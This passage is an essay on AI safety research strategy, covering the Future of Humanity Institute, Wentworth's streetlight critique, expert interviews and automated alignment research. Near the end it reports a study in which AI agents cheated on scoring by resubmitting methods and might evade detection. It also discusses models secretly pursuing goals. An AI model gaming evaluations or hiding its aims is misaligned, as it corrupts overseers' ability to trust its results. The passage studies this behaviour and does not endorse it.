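All these explanations assume that the world would benefit from more people working on broad strategic questions. But few people may do such work because they sensibly judge that it seldom achieves much. Researchers choose problems they expect to solve, and a talented person who avoids a question like the difficulty of alignment may reasonably expect to make little progress on it.

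A commenter on Flynn's essay drew a comparison from experience of medicine. If ten clever outsiders listed every hypothesis about how the medical establishment works, the commenter expected them to "hallucinate some nonsense" that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. AI strategy depends on governments and companies, which are just as complicated. On this view, the field needs people who have spent years inside those institutions more than it needs theorists. The objection is persuasive for questions about how a ministry or a laboratory will behave. It is weaker for questions such as whether a feedback loop speeds up or slows down, because an insider's experience can't replace the mathematics.

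The record since 2017 partly supports the sceptic. Flynn had expected policy work to expand once strategists had done the preliminary work. In 2023 a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy still described people who wanted to reduce existential risk from AI as disagreeing about timelines, the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment and "basically everything else". After nineteen years of looking for crucial considerations, Bostrom told Ough that the things people don't yet know might "radically change the bottom line". People who search for considerations that could reverse their conclusions don't know when they have found the last one, so they cannot easily tell whether they are getting closer to the truth.

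Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, told Ough that much of its research was of low quality and perhaps harmful, because it treated dangers such as AI and pandemics separately instead of studying the institutions that produce all of them. For example, factory farming makes new diseases more likely, while those who profit from it bear little of the risk. A researcher who looks only for better masks will miss that. The institute usually answered that such causes matter but that a small group could do little about them. This is a practical argument, and it leaves open whether her view of risk is more accurate.

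On the other hand, the institute was early to several subjects that later became important. Its members took advanced AI seriously when most experts thought it remote, began work on governance before governments showed much interest, and had a team studying pandemics before 2020. That is a good record for a few dozen people. It is imperfect evidence, because the institute studied many topics, including extraterrestrial life and the upper limits of civilisation, and outsiders are more likely to remember the ones that became important. But the institute repeatedly moved people towards AI and pandemics before events forced anyone to, which is hard to attribute to luck alone.

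These successes were mostly in choosing what to study. The institute was much better at showing that a question mattered than at settling it. If that is typical, a few people looking for neglected questions could be very valuable, while a large number trying to answer them might not be, and the shortage of people would be less serious than Karnofsky believed. This is hard to judge because, by his estimate, fewer than 20 people have worked on these questions, and with so few, progress would be slow whether or not more people would help.

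Ough learned that in 2019 the institute's staff listed threats to its existence in a shared document and voted on them. One suggestion, that "too much of the research ends up on private Google docs", got ten votes, and the most popular got fifteen. Several people named administrative trouble with the university, including a hiring freeze. The staff did not prevent that trouble, and it closed the institute five years later.

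### Attention and capacity in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. How fast the most advanced AI should develop is a broad strategic question, and for most of the previous twenty years only a few dozen people had discussed it seriously.

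The signatures show how much attention the question now gets, but they are little evidence of research, since signing a statement takes minutes. The number of signatories happened to be about the same as McAleese's count of the entire safety field the year before. If every signatory then spent an hour on the question, the total would be well under a year of one person's work, less than a single worldview investigation usually takes.

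A proposal to set the pace also depends on answers the field lacks. Bostrom's models of delay lead to opposite recommendations depending on how risky a launch would be and how quickly safety research would reduce the risk. Anyone who supports a slower pace has to say how much slower, for how long, and what researchers should accomplish in the time gained. Karnofsky listed versions of these questions in 2022. Amodei's most concrete step, admitting outside evaluators, could help answer them by giving independent people access to evidence that only the companies have.

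Research capacity did grow in one area, where METR examined Anthropic's internal data and economists such as Cunningham and his colleagues built models that such data could test. Ough reports that by 2025 Toby Ord and others from the old institute had joined Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligence from Oxford but is not part of the university.

Most of this new work measures how fast AI is improving. These measurements do not show which risks a slower pace would reduce, what to do if one country refuses to slow down, or when it would be safe to speed up again. The companies now employ many people who understand the systems well enough to think about these questions, but those people are also paid to build the systems, and their employers decide what they may publish. Anthropic, for example, withheld the details of its own acceleration.

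## Broad or narrow work: the dispute over where alignment researchers should look

McAleese counted about 600 people in technical AI safety in 2025. A year earlier, the alignment researcher John Wentworth had argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most alignment researchers were working on the wrong problems. His post opens with an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park and searches under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thought most researchers were likewise working where they could make progress and avoiding the problems on which humanity's survival might depend. He had hoped the field would settle on shared methods and then advance quickly, but he now called that hope "basically dead".

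### Why easy problems might win

Wentworth illustrated the pattern with imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it really knows. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. In Wentworth's view, Bob has made no progress on anything likely to decide whether people survive, but this is much harder to measure than whether he has results.

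This kind of selection works quickly. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, 20% of those working on hard problems and 80% of those working on easy ones have results to show, and only those people continue. After two years, two people are left on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones.

Wentworth also described a psychological cause. In his example, Carol is working on the same problem as Alice and realises that if something has tampered with a system's sensors, people may be unable to see that anything is wrong. She has no idea where to start, so she goes back to an easier problem and then finds a reason for doing so.

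Companies also select which safety views to adopt. Wentworth imagined a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and needs a safety strategy. The executive consults two experts, unmistakably modeled on Yudkowsky and Christiano, and adopts the views of the one whose theory can be stretched to permit racing. *What just happened?* makes the broader charge that "pragmatic" alignment research helped the three leading AI companies advance, until the distinction between alignment and capabilities research had lost most of its meaning.

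Wentworth put most of the blame on recruitment. He believed that most newcomers to the field came from effective altruist student clubs, whose typical members lacked the technical knowledge to get started on the hard problems. He proposed recruiting people with about the ability and training of a physics PhD and letting them form a largely separate community that would reward progress on those problems.

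Wentworth acknowledged that selection would favour easy work whether or not it was valuable. His mechanism is therefore a reason not to treat a topic's popularity as evidence of its importance, but it does not show that the popular topics are unimportant. He assumed they were in the post and linked to arguments for that view elsewhere.

### The replies

Some readers disputed the facts about recruitment. One, replying on behalf of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced ones, said that only about 20% of recent participants were undergraduates and about half of those accepted were working professionals. These figures weaken Wentworth's account of who enters the field, though a professional may also lack the technical background he wanted.

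Another reader asked whether anyone had tried giving the hard problems to physicists. Wentworth had only his own impressions, partly from a conference on alignment theory. Others thought the rarer quality was a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did during the decade or so he spent on one of his theories. This makes funding decisions difficult, because during those years a future Einstein may have as little to show as someone who is lost.

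Theorists also disagree about which problems are hard. A commenter pointed out that their lists all differ, and that Christiano once published 27 points in response to Yudkowsky's list, many of them disagreements. At most one of these lists can be entirely right, so a researcher who persists with a hard problem may spend years on one that does not matter. The commenter guessed that such persistence had harmed the field about as much as the streetlight effect had.

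One exchange concerned whether tractable work leads to larger advances. A commenter compared it to early language models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Many academics disliked GPT-2 because making a model bigger was not a new idea, and sceptics could dismiss its fluent text as shallow imitation, but it turned out to be a step towards far more capable systems. Small results in alignment might similarly look trivial until researchers build on them.

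Wentworth replied that the most popular alignment work was also among the worst, and that useful work should still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem. But he made an exception for interpretability, which he thought could plausibly handle the core problems if people had about ten times as long as they seemed to have. Interpretability is experimental work on existing systems, so this large concession suggests that he objected less to tractable work in general than to particular kinds of it. It also suggests that his pessimism depended heavily on how soon he expected superintelligence.

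One critic thought Wentworth had the history backwards, and that the field had wasted years on abstract theory before it began experimenting on real systems. MIRI's theorists had sometimes assumed an agent with unlimited computing power, or one whose thinking was cleanly separated from the world around it. A defender answered that machine learning researchers also use such idealisations, and that MIRI's theorists had been the ones trying to remove that separation. Both points are fair. An idealisation is useful if somebody later checks how far real systems depart from it, and for most of MIRI's history there was no suitable system to check.

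### How many people work on alignment?

In 2026 two safety researchers posted *PSA*, which claimed that almost nobody was working directly on how to align a superintelligence. They listed as exceptions the Alignment Research Center (which pursues a research idea of Christiano's), a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. They wrote that most other safety researchers were testing what models can do, assessing risks, designing ways to contain untrustworthy systems, or working on policy. An earlier essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, had similarly claimed that far fewer people worked on the problem than outsiders supposed.

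The first long reply, apparently by Christiano himself, estimated that a few hundred people did "direct alignment work", counting research on supervising AI systems, on how training carries over to new situations, and on interpretability. The reply agreed that too few people were looking for methods that would work at any level of capability, and that other methods might fail during an intelligence explosion, but called it a huge mistake to conclude that incremental work does not help. *PSA* then changed its title, calling the old one unnecessarily provocative, and added that it was neutral about whether the shortage was bad. Neither author worked on alignment.

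The two sides largely agreed about what researchers were doing. As another commenter noted, "alignment" can mean finding methods that hold for an AI of any ability, or finding methods that hold for the first superintelligent systems, which could then help to align their successors. Very few people work on the first problem, while a few hundred may be contributing to the second. The second plan depends on progress being slow enough for the first superintelligent systems to do this work before someone builds something much more capable.

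Incremental work also looks more relevant now because current systems probably resemble the ones people worry about. Ten years earlier, Christiano had argued that large neural networks might reach human level without any new insight into intelligence, and that alignment research should probably focus mainly on this possibility. Researchers can now test, for example, whether a model's written reasoning shows that it is about to misbehave. One objection is that researchers would have to build a superintelligence before they could run such an experiment on it.

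The commenters tried to settle the matter by looking at how the first nuclear reactor was built. One claimed that scientists had built it by trial and error, without a developed theory. Another replied that its designers already knew what a multiplication factor above 1 would do, and had invented control rods to stop the reaction. They could not calculate the factor from theory, so they had to measure it to find out how close the reactor was to the dangerous level. Alignment researchers can run plenty of experiments, but they have not agreed on a comparable measure of danger.

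### Seventeen interviews

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 what the first human-level AI would look like, whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which research would reduce the risk most, and what mistakes the safety community had made. To find out what they thought the field was for, he asked them to imagine that the community had prevented a catastrophe and to say what it had done.

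| What the community had done | People who emphasised it | People who objected |
|---|---|---|
| Found technical solutions, such as thorough safety tests | 8 | – |
| Helped to get AI regulated | 7 | 2 |
| Spread safety tools and a concern for safety among developers | 6 | – |
| Improved society's basic understanding of the problem | 4 | – |
| Slowed development | 3 | 1 |

People could give several answers, and no answer had a clear majority. They also disagreed about research directions. Interpretability was the most popular, with six people in favour, but two opposed it.

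Nine of the 17 interviewees thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. One of them, Alex Turner, complained that people trusted loose analogies and did not look for ways to test their theories. Another interviewee, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, included Wentworth's own research among the theoretical programmes he expected to be of little help. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's older work, saying that there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but by the time of his interview he thought the best work was all empirical.

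Holly Elmore, who favours public campaigning, suspected that safety researchers wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. She was making Wentworth's accusation against a different target, and it applies to work on his hard problems as well as on easy ones, since a theorist may also choose problems that suit a theorist's training.

Some of the experts doubted the value of broad strategic thinking. A handful objected to the aim of McLean's project because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time theorizing about how their work would help. Richard Ngo found some of Open Philanthropy's reports too high-level to be reliable and preferred Epoch AI's studies of trends. He thought understanding a subject usually helps in ways nobody can plan. Ajeya Cotra accepted that better understanding would also speed up AI. She compared developers to drivers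 in fog, heading for a cliff with piles of gold along the way. Clearing the fog would let them drive faster, but they would at least see the cliff.

McLean chose people for their varied opinions and backgrounds, their seniority, and how easily he could reach them. He approached several people at MIRI, which many interviewees criticised, but none was available. Even if the 17 interviewees had been a random sample, nine of them holding a view would be consistent with anything from about 31% to 74% of the field holding it. His counts are also minimums, because he did not raise every topic with everyone. The interviews show that senior people disagreed about what the field should be trying to achieve, but they cannot establish which views are most common.

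### When is it worth stopping to choose?

Disagreement of this kind may justify more broad research, but that research takes time that people could spend on narrow problems. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a field has 100 researcher-years available and two possible directions, one useful and one useless. If everyone works on one direction chosen at random, the field gets 50 useful years on average. Splitting people evenly between the two guarantees 50. Now suppose a broad study takes 10 researcher-years and raises the chance of choosing the useful direction to 60%. The remaining 90 years give 0.6 × 90 = 54 useful years on average, so the study is worthwhile.

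In general, let *N* be the size of the field in researcher-years, *c* the cost of the study and *q* the chance of choosing well after it. The study pays if

*q*(*N* − *c*) > *N*/2

| Size of field (researcher-years) | Useful years if people choose blindly | Useful years after the study | Accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 100% |
| 50 | 25 | 24 | 62.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 54 | 55.6% |
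| 1,000 | 500 | 594 | 50.5% |

In the smallest field, the study takes half of everyone's time, so even a perfect answer would only make up for the time lost. In a large field, it takes a much smaller share, so it can be worthwhile even if its answer is barely more reliable than a coin toss.

Researchers also have to act on the study's result. If some of the remaining researchers follow it and the rest choose blindly, at least 56% must follow it in the field of 100 for the study to be worthwhile. Wentworth's account of funding suggests that they might not, since a researcher with visible results has little reason to abandon the work that produced them.

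With about 600 people in technical safety, a study requiring ten person-years would take less than 2% of the field's work for one year and would need to be only about 51% accurate to be worthwhile. The work required is therefore a poor reason to avoid such studies. A better reason is that they may be inaccurate, since a study that is wrong more often than right does harm if people follow it. Soares and Thorstad both read Carlsmith's long strategic report, yet their probabilities of disaster differed by a factor of more than 700,000, so at least one careful reader was badly wrong.

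### Plan first, or start somewhere?

In 2019 Convergence, a research group concerned with existential risk, argued that the field needed more strategy research. Its researchers wanted people to begin by mapping the important questions and working out which answers would be most valuable. As one of them understood him, Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought people should instead just try to find something of value. They would learn sooner whether they were good at the work, and where they started mattered less while there were many easy discoveries to make.

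The illustration shows how strong Dafoe's position can be. Suppose the 100 researcher-years begin in a randomly chosen direction, and 10 researcher-years of work reveal whether it is useless. If it is, everyone switches. The field is equally likely to get 100 or 90 useful researcher-years, an average of 95. Even a perfect study that took 10 researcher-years would leave only 90.

This works only if researchers can tell when their work is failing. A researcher who builds a poor detector for faulty code soon finds out, but one whose method works on every present model and would fail on a superintelligence may see only success until it is too late to switch. Planning first is therefore most valuable for problems where researchers learn least from experience, though planners also have the least evidence about those problems.

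Convergence had encouraged people to publish their strategic ideas. Wei Dai, an independent thinker who had been doing so on public forums, replied that professional strategists hardly ever responded. Convergence's researcher suggested that these strategists had little incentive to reply, since people at the Future of Humanity Institute or OpenAI could get quick comments from colleagues.

### What if machines do the narrow work?

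These calculations treat researchers' time as scarce. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of the researchers' work. They chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and reward hacking. For each fault, they had five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce it by retraining a small model.

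An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score from a separate program, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score was the geometric mean of several test results, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

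For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so owed something to luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers $150.

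Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help; thirty runs with one did about as well as thirty without. These ideas were only methods for fixing a given fault, so the result does not show that agents can do research without human direction. People had already chosen the ten faults and the tests that defined success. The choice of tests mattered because agents that worked against a single test found methods that did not generalise.

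The agents also showed something like the streetlight effect. They followed the dominant literature, using the same basic technique in 98% of their methods for sycophancy and 95% of those for power-seeking. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel proposals, the winning method for power-seeking did much better in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, but the one for sycophancy did worse.

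In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The score covered only the ten chosen faults, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that the two versions were nearly equal in other respects.

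Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests only approximate how models behave in real use, and that they did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some faults have no test because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Others may appear only during days of independent work, so an agent could not try hundreds of methods for fixing them at half an hour each. They therefore worry that automated alignment may advance more slowly than AI capabilities. They caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, most often by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, and warn that agents trying harder to escape detection could do worse things.

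Whether such agents make it more valuable to choose problems well depends on what they replace. If they make every researcher ten times as productive at narrow work, a study that occupies a tenth of the researchers still reduces output by a tenth, and the break-even accuracy stays at 55.6%. If the agents instead work largely unaided and add the equivalent of 1,000 researcher-years to the original 100, the study's ten years of human time are less than 1% of the total, and the break-even accuracy falls to about 50.5%.

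Abundant labour can also make the choice less important. If the field split its 1,100 years evenly between the two directions, it would get 550 useful years for certain, which might be enough to solve the problem. Where a quick test shows which direction works, agents can try both. With automation, careful choice therefore matters most where success is hard to recognise, as it is for the faults that have no tests.

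Automating the choice of research directions may also be difficult. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute class steering research as a task that lacks clear standards and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect people to set the targets at first and agents to take over more of this later, until the human role resembles that of a research funder. If developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people do not notice.

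A large amount of automated research could then create false confidence even if every paper were sound. Suppose ten papers each halve the odds that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the odds start at even and the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the papers are worthless, and their results don't reveal whether it is. The overall probability is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. An eleventh paper of the same kind would barely change that figure, but a good test of the assumption could change it a lot.

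Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring agents' judgement on finished research too recent to have been in their training data. An agent would receive the project's early notes and code and decide how to continue, and evaluators could then compare its choices with what the human researchers did. The same method could test human strategists. However, the method would favour people and agents who are good at choosing among problems that somebody eventually solved, while Wentworth's complaint was about the problems that researchers give up on.
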